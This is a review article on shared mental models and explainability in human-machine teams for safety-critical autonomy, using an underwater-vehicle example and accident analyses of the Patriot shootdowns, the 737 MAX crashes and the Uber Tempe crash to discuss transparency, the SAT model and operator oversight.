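# Shared Mental Models and Explainability in Human-Machine Teams for Safety-Critical Autonomy

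## What is a shared mental model in a team of people and machines?

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, used to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Members of a team have a shared mental model when their pictures agree, or fit together, well enough for each member to predict the others. Psychologists proposed the idea around 1990 to explain how good crews coordinate with very little talk. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have since applied it to teams in which some members are machines, such as self-driving vehicles, drones, weapons, and software that recommends decisions. Much of what these teams do is safety-critical, meaning that an error by the person or the machine can kill or injure people or do serious damage.

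Suppose an operator, on a ship or ashore, is supervising an uncrewed underwater vehicle. The vehicle finishes surveying a patch of seabed and sets off for its next waypoint, but partway there it leaves its route and rises to the surface. In the example mission in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022), it surfaces for a harmless reason. It needs a GPS fix to correct its estimate of its own position, and it resumes the transit once it has one. An operator who knows about this behaviour waits, but one who doesn't may recall a healthy vehicle. Even an operator who has learned to expect the behaviour may mistake a real fault for another position fix. Underwater links are slow, low-bandwidth and unreliable, so when the vehicle does something unexpected, the control room often has almost no information to explain it.

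According to *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (2024), fully autonomous underwater vehicles still need operators to plan missions, monitor them and intervene. In one pipeline-inspection system, the vehicle identifies possible cracks and sends the scans to the operator, who either asks for a close-up or lets the mission continue.

### Models, awareness and autonomy

A mental model is the mechanism by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. Lim and Klein (2006) quote this standard definition, from Rouse and Morris, in *Team mental models and team performance*. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) traces the idea, which is older than the term, to Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 wrote of thinking as the use of "small-scale models" of reality. Philip Johnson-Laird turned it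 into a theory in the early 1980s. Mental models save effort and are often wrong. Donald Norman's example is a user who presses a calculator's clear key many more times than necessary, a habit that works even though the user's picture of the machine is false.

An operator's mental model of a remote vehicle has a functional part (what the vehicle is doing) and a structural part (how it works). *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) uses this division in describing MIRIAM, a chat assistant that answers operators' questions about such vehicles. A machine's "mental model" is only the stored representation that serves the same purpose: a map, a plan, the rules for when to surface, and any data it holds about the operator. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version for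 underwater vehicles. Several large language models use an ontology (a structured store of a domain's concepts and the relations between them) to judge whether a given vehicle can carry out a mission, to plan it and to run it in simulation.

Situation awareness concerns the present moment, while a mental model sits in long-term memory and serves for many missions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US scientific advisory committee, adopts Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting how they will develop. For the operator, these might be that the vehicle is on the surface, that it is there for a position fix, and that it will dive again within minutes. An operator with a good mental model can still make a fair guess about the situation when the communications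 link is down, but one without a model can see on a perfect live display that the vehicle has surfaced and still not know why.

*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* distinguishes automation, which carries out predetermined functions, from autonomous systems, which choose among courses of action under uncertainty and with some independence. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and the National Academies committee defines it by asking whom the system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. The underwater vehicle, for example, may be free to surface without approval but not to change the survey area.

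A human-machine team consists of at least one person and one machine with some freedom of action, whose work toward a common goal is interdependent. Interdependence is the most important part of this definition. A soldier relies on a gun, a helmet and a map, but none of them is a teammate, as the committee observes in its chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" because he thinks it misleads users about what the machine can do. He argues that "supertool" or "tele-bot" would make it clearer that the person is in charge. The committee kept the metaphor, but conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of a good teammate and agreed that people should be in charge. The disagreement is narrower than the vocabulary suggests, because both sides want a person to control the machine, and the underwater operator has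 to predict the vehicle's behavior under either name.

### From bomber crews to robots

In 1952, Hemphill and Rush gave B-29 bomber crews in training a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven fellow crew members. Crews that scored better also received better ratings. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, cite this as perhaps the first indirect evidence for shared mental models, though the term came into use much later.

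Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse introduced the term "shared mental model" to team research in 1990. They wanted to explain a part of teamwork that is hard to observe, which is how expert crews adapt to one another's needs without sending many messages, especially when there is no time. They proposed that members use common knowledge to form expectations of each other, and then act on those expectations. In the mid-1990s, Stout and colleagues acknowledged that very few studies had measured the models and tied them to performance. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), by Mathieu and colleagues, did so with 56 pairs of undergraduates flying a combat simulation on a personal computer. Lim and Klein studied the same question in 71 infantry teams in the Singapore Army.

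In 2010, Jonker and colleagues extended the definition to machines by rewriting it so that a person and a program could be interchanged. On their account, two models are shared to the extent that they give the same answers to the same questions about the task and the team, which requires no claim about minds. In 2017, Scheutz and colleagues proposed a software framework to equip robots with shared mental models. Gervits and colleagues then built it, and in 2020 they claimed the first empirical support for the benefits of shared mental models in human-agent teams. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* raises what seems a decisive objection to calling the result a human-robot shared model: the robots shared a model among themselves, but nobody elicited the human's model or compared it with theirs.

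Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, go further and deny that intelligent autonomous systems can share situation awareness with people at all. They argue that the machines lack the variety of responses that a complex environment requires, cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise, and have no equivalent of pain or pleasure to signal that something matters. This is a conceptual argument, and at least its first two premises could become false as machines change. It also sets a demanding standard, close to requiring that two agents understand a situation in the same way. Mutual prediction requires only that the operator expect the vehicle to surface and that the vehicle have a usable estimate of when the operator can answer.

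### What the models contain

In 1993, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse listed four models that the members of an effective team should share. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* extends the same four to teams with autonomous members. The examples below apply them to the underwater mission.

| Model | What it covers | Underwater example |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The technology and how it works | The vehicle's position estimate drifts while it is submerged |
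| Task | Procedures, strategies, contingencies, environment | A transit can pause for a position fix and then resume |
| Team interaction | Roles, responsibilities, patterns of communication | The vehicle reports when it surfaces; only the operator may change the survey area |
| Teammates | The others' knowledge, skills, preferences, strengths and weaknesses | The vehicle misses cracks in murky water; the operator is watching three vehicles at once |

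Mathieu and colleagues grouped the first two as "taskwork" and the last two as "teamwork", and many later studies measure only those two broad kinds. The finer division is still useful. For example, an operator can know the vehicle's hardware and the route thoroughly but be baffled by the surfacing because their task model lacks one contingency.

The list fits machines imperfectly. In an aircraft, the radar is equipment and the officer who runs it is a teammate, but the underwater vehicle is both. Its operator has to understand its batteries and sonar, as with any tool, and also how it chooses what to do next, which is closer to knowing a colleague. Even the first kind of knowledge can be limited. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications for Improved Command* (2018) notes that people in a remote control centre may not know the capabilities and likely behaviours of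 every vehicle in a complex mission.

### Agreement, accuracy and fit

Two team members can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose the vehicle's position estimate is 200 metres out, and the operator's screen plots the track from that same estimate. The operator's idea of where the vehicle is and where it will go next would match the vehicle's own estimates, but the survey would cover the wrong strip of seabed. Lim and Klein describe the same problem in human teams, where members who share a mistaken idea of the priorities may work smoothly toward secondary goals, with little conflict to alert anyone.

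Agreement is enough for some matters, such as which side to take when people pass in a corridor, but others, such as the flight characteristics of an aircraft, have a right answer. Researchers differ on whether the definition of a shared mental model should include accuracy. Jonker and colleagues leave it out because it compares a member with a standard rather than with a teammate. That definition is defensible, but somebody still has to check accuracy, because much of what an underwater operator needs to know has a right answer. Lim and Klein found that similarity and accuracy both predicted performance in the infantry teams they studied, although earlier studies of accuracy had reached contradictory results.

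Teammates do not need to have the same knowledge. Stout and colleagues give the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a second officer who runs the radar. The pilot does not need to know in detail how the radar works, but does need to recognise when crucial flight information is missing from the radar scope, in order to give it to the officer in time. Their models are compatible because each covers what the other person needs and when. Stout and colleagues concede that it is hard to specify exactly which parts must overlap without experiments.

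Endsley draws a parallel distinction, which the National Academies also use, between team and shared situation awareness. Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness their job requires. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same picture of what their jobs have in common. A team of people and machines has to rely on fit more than a human crew does because its members take in different data through different sensors and interpret it differently. The operator and the vehicle both need to know the goal, the boundaries of the area, the conditions for surfacing and the division of authority, but the operator does not need every sonar return, and the vehicle does not need the client's reasons for the survey.

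### Cognition as interaction

In *Interactive team cognition*, Cooke, Gorman and colleagues reject the assumption behind all of this, that a team's thinking takes place inside its members. They make three claims: team cognition is an activity, not a property or a product; researchers should measure and study it at the team level; and it cannot be separated from its context. Their example of a team is a nurse, a surgeon and an anaesthetist at work, as opposed to a typing pool, where everyone does the same job alone. On this view, matching knowledge does not guarantee that a team will work well, because a member may know the right thing and pass it on too late.

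An experiment described by the National Academies illustrates the theory. A remotely piloted aircraft was controlled by a crew of two people and a program, a "synthetic teammate" that could exchange messages in restricted natural language. The program communicated well enough, but it did not anticipate what its human teammates needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the processing of targets. The people then adopted the program's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole team.

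This result fits the interactive theory, because the damage spread through the pattern of exchanges. It is also consistent with the older theory, because a program that fails to anticipate its teammates' needs lacks the teammate model that Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse listed. The National Academies committee combines the two views, treating team cognition as communication and coordination in addition to shared knowledge.

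The best way to study a team operating an underwater vehicle depends largely on the communication link. During a dive with almost no communication, there is little interaction to study, and the operator relies on the information both sides had at launch. Researchers proposed shared mental models for this situation, in which team members cannot talk and must act on expectations. When several people in a control room run several vehicles over a steady connection, studying their messages probably reveals more than comparing what each person knows.

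### Display transparency and explainability

An operator can maintain a usable mental model of the vehicle only if the vehicle supplies information about itself. The National Academies committee divides this information into display transparency and explainability. Display transparency gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, as part of situation awareness. A status line that reads "surfacing for position fix, next dive in six minutes" would serve this purpose. Explainability gives backward-looking information about the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation. For example, the vehicle could report that it broke off its transit because its position uncertainty had passed a set limit.

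A display supports awareness now, while an explanation mainly repairs the mental model, which improves awareness the next time. In the committee's opinion, decisions in fast-moving operations will rest mostly on displays, because people under a heavy workload cannot absorb a long explanation. But an explanation looks back at the system's choice, which may come well before the action. When a system recommends a course of action and waits for approval, the operator may have time to read the reasons and consider them before deciding. Displays and explanations both affect trust calibration, the matching of a person's trust in a system to what the system can do in the current situation.

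The National Academies committee expects that people will struggle to maintain accurate mental models of machine learning systems whose capabilities and behaviour change as they learn, and that training will not solve the problem. If new software changes the conditions under which the vehicle surfaces, an operator who predicted its behaviour correctly last month will now be wrong, and will have no reason to suspect it until the vehicle does something unexpected.

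## What goes wrong when operators and autonomous systems misread each other?

Official investigators have reconstructed three sets of accidents in which people and machines misread each other or their surroundings. US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Only the test car came close to being autonomous. The Patriot and the 737 MAX used conventional automation, but their operators also had to work out quickly what a machine was doing and whether to overrule it.

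### The Patriot shootdowns

Late on 22 March 2003, a battery of Patriot, a US Army air defence system, was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when it began tracking a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the system's computer compared the aircraft's flight profile with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide and were so broad that the Tornado met them when it started its descent. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, got no reply, and fired, killing both members of the Tornado's crew.

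The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They did not know that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, and neither did its aircrew, probably because a power failure had triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could query only the encrypted IFF mode because it had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor view of the surrounding airspace.

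The IFF query was also a weaker check than it looked, because the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles. When the crew queried the track and got no reply, they were partly repeating the computer's reasoning, so a single broken transmitter was counted as evidence twice.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, this time after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it (FlightGlobal, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the F-16's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

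The board also noted that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army trained crews to trust the software. This approach makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory study, adds that operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but that this information never reached operator training. The designers left operators whatever the automation could not handle, with little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the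 skills needed for situation awareness atrophy.

### The 737 MAX crashes

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX pushes the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appears too high. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, records that the two angle-of-attack sensors on Lion Air flight 610 disagreed by about 21 degrees from the take-off run onwards on 29 October 2018. Investigators told the victims' families that MCAS was prone to act on the bad value because it relied too heavily on a single input, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

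As the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The two pilots' displays then showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, and the first officer took more than a minute to find it. He had just started reading it aloud when the flaps finished retracting, and in the same second MCAS moved the tail's stabilizer to push the nose down. The captain trimmed the nose back up. MCAS activated 21 times in a little over five minutes, and the pilots countered it each time. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed the nose up for three seconds, but the automatic trim soon ran nose-down for eight. The aircraft hit the Java Sea shortly afterwards, killing all 189 people on board.

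The pilots died, so we can only infer what they believed from what they said and did. The words that KNKT quotes in its history of the flight concern airspeed, altitude and an unspecified "flight control problem". The crew called into the cockpit an engineer travelling as a passenger, and the captain asked someone to look at what had happened. These actions suggest that the crew had no explanation. They had little chance of having one, since neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. The aircraft's log recorded a problem from an earlier flight, but the cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of it before departure.

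KNKT told the families that regulators had approved MCAS on incorrect assumptions, according to a presentation obtained by The Jakarta Post (2019). The committee's analysis examines assumptions about how soon pilots would recognise a flight-control failure, how they would react, and how heavy their workload would be. In effect, certification relied on a mental model of the crew that nobody had checked against a crew facing a shaking control column, conflicting instruments and a missing checklist all at once.

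The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people (AirInsight, 2019). KNKT calls it similar because it also involved an erroneous angle of attack. This gives reason to suspect the same design weakness, but it doesn't show that the second crew misunderstood the same things. The Ethiopian pilots may well have known more than the Lion Air pilots, because the US regulator had issued an emergency directive in 2018, after the first crash.

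### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a Tempe street at about 45 miles per hour while a woman pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives enough detail to compare the software's outputs with where the operator was looking.

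| Seconds before impact | What the software computed | What the operator was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No detection yet | Begins looking down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects a "vehicle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) detects an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
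| 2.6 to 2.5 | "Bicycle", first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle" in the car's path; emergency; braking suppressed for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Suppression continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
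| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The software tracked the woman but never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as an object that had just appeared. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

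Uber's engineers assumed that an attentive operator would see a hazard and act in time. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She presumably believed that the car would cope, as it had the 73 times she had completed the route, but the NTSB established only where she was looking, not what she thought. A camera filmed her face for the company's records, but the braking logic the NTSB describes did not depend on whether she was watching the road. Her assumption and the engineers' were both wrong, since she relied on the car to notice pedestrians while its design relied on her to do so.

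The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It argued that a new tablet had simplified the second person's job of logging unusual events. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people per car.

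### Misunderstanding among the other causes

According to the investigators, poor understanding between people and machines only partly explains these accidents, as the table shows for the three best-documented events.

| Kind of failure | Patriot and Tornado | Lion Air 610 | Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and signals | Tornado's IFF did not reply | Angle-of-attack sensors disagreed | The driving system reported no fault |
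| Design | Very broad missile criteria | One bad input could trigger nose-down trim repeatedly | Discarded tracking history; suppressed braking |
| Training and manuals | Focused on generic threats, not on false alarms | Omitted MCAS | Covered jaywalkers and the system's limits |
| Staffing and organisation | Battery without its own communications suite | Known problem not discussed before departure | One operator; infrequent checks of the video |
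| Understanding | Crew took a broad category for a specific threat | Crew could not tell what was moving the trim | Operator was not watching; designers assumed that she was |

Lion Air is the clearest failure of a mental model, because the pilots did not know that one of the aircraft's systems existed. In the Patriot case, the crew knew what the symbol meant but not how little evidence supported it. Tempe is the weakest example, because the NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the driving system as a factor, and her instructors had trained her to expect jaywalkers. She was not paying attention, which the NTSB attributes to automation complacency, a form of over-reliance that researchers also try to measure directly.

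Even in the Lion Air crash, the missing knowledge was one cause among several. Molloy (2019) observed in *Lion Air Flight 610* that KNKT listed nine contributing factors, and that although Boeing's part set events in motion, the crash would not have happened without the others. KNKT addressed recommendations to the airline, its maintenance company, a sensor repair firm, air traffic services, Boeing and the regulators.

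### Would an explanation have come in time?

The Patriot crew had a minute, enough time to read one more line on the display. That line could have said that the classification rested on a descent profile shared by many objects and on the lack of a reply in one of the two IFF modes in use. The crew might then have hesitated, and that might have been enough to save the Tornado, because the inquiry thought it would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed. But the Tornado met every criterion, so an accurate list of reasons could also have reassured the crew that they were right to fire. To be useful, the explanation would have had to show how weak the evidence was, not only give the reasons for the decision. Waiting was also dangerous, since a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery. Working communications and a cockpit warning of IFF failure seem more reliable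 safeguards than a better explanation.

The Lion Air pilots had more time and were looking for a cause. A message that MCAS was trimming the nose down and that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have given them the information they lacked. It would have needed to be very short and include an action to take, because the first officer was already reading a checklist while controllers kept giving him new headings. It would also have needed data from both sensors, because an explanation based on the faulty reading alone would have indicated that the nose was dangerously high.

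A program that can compare the sensors and report a disagreement could also be designed not to act when they disagree. Boeing redesigned MCAS along these lines. It now activates only if both sensors agree and only once per erroneous event, and pilots can always override it with the control column. Boeing also added the missing information to its manuals and pilot training, a form of explanation that pilots receive months before they need it.

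In Tempe, no explanation of the emergency could have worked, because the software identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and had registered no danger before then. The operator had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian from the moment of first detection, so she would have needed no help from the software if she had been watching the road. An alert that the classification kept changing could in principle have come more than three seconds before impact, but it is unclear whether operators would have heeded it, given how worried Uber already was about false alarms.

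Automatic braking was a better remedy. Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the standard system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. The car would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber told the NTSB that its own revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Both companies had an interest in the results, and Volvo's simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, closed-course tests by an independent British laboratory supported the same conclusion.

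Explanations can also help engineers in after-action reviews. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators sometimes met people crossing mid-block. If those encounters produced the same unstable classifications, an engineer reviewing the logs could have found the fault before anyone was hurt.

### How far accident reports can be trusted

These counterfactuals are guesses, and the reports behind them also have limits. The NTSB does not assign fault, and KNKT warns that its reports may mislead anyone who uses them for a purpose other than safety. Because safety investigators look for things to fix, they probably pay more attention to causes that somebody can act on.

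Evidence about what operators believed is particularly weak. The Lion Air findings depend on recorders. The Tempe operator survived, but phone and tablet records contradict her statements to investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. For the Patriot incidents, the full Defense Science Board report is classified, as are some of the inquiries that Hawley drew on, and the board says there is "often insufficient data" to establish exact causes. Hawley also cautions against blaming crews too heavily for doing roughly what the Army had trained them to do.

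Accident reports are also a poor guide to how often misreadings happen. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements by US Patriot units, a rate of 18 percent. The Defense Science Board compares the same incidents with 41,000 flights and perhaps millions of occasions when a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft. Both calculations are correct, and the first is useful to an officer about to fire, while the second is useful to a pilot planning a route. But neither can be used to work out how many times a crew doubted a wrong symbol and held fire.

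### Reported AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war

Much less is established about the use of AI to select targets in Iran. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026), a defence publication, says American and Israeli forces have used AI to identify and select targets. It relays an allegation that a US strike on an Iranian school relied on outdated data. It says an algorithm "reportedly" identified the target and that human oversight failed to catch the error, but later says only that the people reviewing the strike "may have approved" it on outdated data.

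The commentary reports that the UN Human Rights Council's independent fact-finding mission on Iran has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike is a potential war crime. As reported, this finding concerns the strike's legality and does not establish whether an algorithm chose the school or what the reviewers saw.

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary published in April 2026 by the British defence institute RUSI, warns that public accounts may also be mistaken about the technology. Claims that US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a war had set off rumours and misunderstandings about military AI. RUSI points out that armed forces have used algorithms for decades, and thinks the argument over AI obscures a deeper question about how much deliberation they are giving up for speed. It regards the reported tempo as beyond what people could manage unaided.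 Even so, a daily total is weak evidence of how long anyone examined a particular target, since planners may have prepared many of them before the war.

If the allegation about old data is right, the most useful explanation would have been the date of the information behind the target. Explaining how the algorithm ranked the building would not have helped a reviewer who assumed that its inputs were current. But an outdated entry on a paper target list could have led to the same strike. So to show that the AI made a difference, an investigator would need to establish what the software recommended, what the reviewers could see, how long they had, and whether they would have caught the error without the software.

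## What must each side know about the other?

A human-machine team can suffer when the people lack information about the machine or when the machine lacks information about the people. The Patriot crew did not know how little evidence lay behind a symbol, and the Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In Tempe, the car's braking logic took no account of whether the operator was watching the road.

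*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) argues that an operator needs to know a machine's plan, reasoning and expected outcome to intervene effectively, and that the machine needs a representation of the operator's intent, constraints and overall objective to choose the best plan. For the underwater vehicle, the requirements might look like this:

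| The operator needs the vehicle's | Example | The vehicle needs the operator's | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Survey the whole pipeline | Intent | Find damage that needs repair before winter |
| Current plan | Finish the northern half, then go south | Priorities | Full coverage matters more than speed |
| Abilities | Can hold still beside a pipe for a close-up | Authority | May change the survey area; the client may not |
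| Limits | Five hours of battery left | Knowledge | Has seen no sonar images since the last dive |
| Confidence | Position good to within 20 metres | Workload | Watching three vehicles |
| Likely errors | Misses cracks in murky water | Likely next action | Will ask for a close-up of any reported crack |

Some entries in the table hardly change during a mission, so both sides can load them before launch. Others, such as confidence and workload, go out of date within minutes, which is a problem when the link has little bandwidth.

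Both sides also need the same understanding of who does what and when a task changes hands. Some machines act on their own in circumstances that people have defined beforehand, such as when the operator is overloaded or too slow to react. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, give the example of a weapon that shoots down an incoming missile by itself once a deadline has passed. An operator who does not know the deadline may think there is still time to refuse.

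Finally, the team needs a way to notice and repair disagreement, which can stay hidden for a long time. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, describes a scientific team whose AI agent asked structured questions, one at a time, before the team settled on an analysis. Three team members each gave a different answer to the same question. Had it not been asked, they could have gone on working from different plans.

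### The SAT model

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is a scheme for deciding what a machine should tell its operator. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed it in 2014, basing it partly on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Each level of SAT supplies what a person needs for the matching level of awareness:

- Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and plan. For example, "On the surface for a position fix; survey resumes afterwards."
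- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. For example, "Position error passed the 20-metre limit for this survey."
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain the forecast is. For example, "Diving again in about six minutes; battery probably sufficient to finish."

In Endsley's account, the levels build on one another, since people have to perceive something before they can understand it. But the SAT levels are independent kinds of information, so a designer can choose which to send. SAT Level 2 makes display transparency harder to distinguish from explainability, because it shows reasons on a live display.

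Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues use an abstract example to show why reasons are useful to someone who has to approve a plan. Suppose the machine reports that it planned around three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report the machine lacks that one of them no longer matters. The operator can tell the machine to drop that constraint and plan again. If the machine had sent only the finished plan, the operator might never have realised that a better one was possible.

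In the original model, information passed only from machine to person. The 2018 paper extends it into a "Dynamic SAT" model with two additions. The first is a set of loops within the machine's decision-making. When the machine changes its plan, it must update which constraints matter and what outcomes it predicts, and when a prediction fails, it replans. The paper's example is a vehicle that predicts it will reach a sign, gets stuck in a mud puddle on the way, and has to adopt the new goal of getting out.

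The other addition is a "privileged loop" for the human. Weather and terrain also influence a machine's decisions, but the operator can step in at any time to change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the forecast. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a ground robot on its way to watch a bridge falls behind schedule just as the surveillance becomes more urgent. The operator can raise the weight that the planning software gives to timeliness and look at the revised course of action, or propose sending a drone and let the software work out the consequences. In both cases the human and the machine exchange information, but the human is "the senior partner".

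The evidence for the two halves of the model is very uneven. Several experiments have tested SAT displays that inform the operator, with mostly favourable results. But Barnes and colleagues point out that these experiments measured static decisions, with each trial "a frozen slice of time" independent of the one before. The two-way half was a proposal, though parts of it already existed. IMPACT, a US military project for managing several uncrewed vehicles at once, had interfaces that let an operator revise the software's planning constraints and ask for the reasons behind a plan. A display for a simulated robotic mule was a smaller first step. It showed soldiers what the robot inferred they were doing, and the researchers planned to add controls for correcting those inferences and test them later.

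Even a perfect list of requirements can include more information than a person can take in. Scali and Macredie (2019), in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, argue that time pressure and the number of things to track limit what a machine can usefully convey. They imagine a software navigator that directs a human driver to a series of waypoints. When there are few waypoints, the navigator gives the exact position of each. When there are many, it shows only the next waypoint and a map of where the rest are densest. The driver must have practised with both views and must be able to tell when the navigator has switched between them. The paper offers no data, but its advice suits the underwater operator, who would rather have one reliable line about each of three vehicles than a full account of one.

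### Observability, predictability and directability

Coactive Design, an approach published by Johnson and colleagues in 2014, starts from the fact that people and machines depend on each other's work. Lindley and colleagues take from it three requirements for joint activity. Observability means each side can see the parts of the other's state that its own work depends on. Predictability means each acts in ways the other can anticipate. Directability means each can influence what the other does next. The Defense Science Board's 2016 study of autonomy treated low levels of all three as barriers to human trust, along with poor auditability and weak mutual understanding of common goals.

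Observability, predictability and directability are most useful as questions to ask about a design. When the underwater vehicle surfaces, can the operator find out why? Could the operator have predicted that it would surface? Can the operator tell it to stay down? A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. The Lion Air pilots could trim the nose back up, so they had some ability to direct the aircraft, but they could not observe what kept pushing it down.

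SAT levels 1 and 2 mostly support observability, and level 3 supports predictability. The original model had nothing for directability, which the privileged loop added in the 2018 extension. I would call the loop the more important half of that extension, at least for safety, except that it is useless to an operator who cannot tell when to use it.

The demands also apply to the operator, and some are easy to meet. An operator who sets a status to "away until 14:30" becomes more observable to the vehicle, which can then avoid surfacing with a question at 14:10. But predictability can conflict with adaptation. A vehicle that learns that one operator likes early warnings may start surfacing sooner and surprise the colleague who takes over at midnight.

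### How a machine can represent a person

The simplest method is to ask the operator for goals, limits and priorities, which the machine stores as rules or numbers, like the weight on timeliness in the bridge example. Stated preferences fail when they are incomplete or out of date. Barnes and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to "put a glass of water down". A person looks for a table, but a robot that takes the words literally might drop the glass or leave it on the floor.

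Lindley and colleagues encountered outdated preferences in their own work. They kept goals and specifications in a shared repository that AI agents consulted first. The team's intentions developed in meetings and working sessions with the agents, but the files often stayed the same. The repository held transcripts of 186 meetings, and this volume made it harder to tell what an agent was relying on. A stored preference therefore needs a date, an owner and some sign of whether it still applies.

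A machine can also infer a person's goals from their actions. A common method is Bayesian inference, in which the machine assigns a probability to each possible goal, then raises the probability of the goals that would make the observed action likely. Suppose the underwater vehicle assigns equal probability to two goals, taking a close-up and ending the dive, and the operator then sends "hold position". If operators send that command 60 percent of the time when they want a close-up and 20 percent of the time when they want to end the dive, the probability of a close-up rises from 50 to 75 percent.

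The calculation is correct, but the operator may have paused the vehicle to avoid an approaching fishing boat. The vehicle could not have inferred that goal because it was not on the list, so it would report 75 percent confidence in a wrong answer. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Seo and others that used Bayesian inference to detect mismatched mental models in simulated healthcare teams. The method relied on specified models of the task and of how teammates behave. An operator may not behave as specified in an emergency, when good inference would be most valuable.

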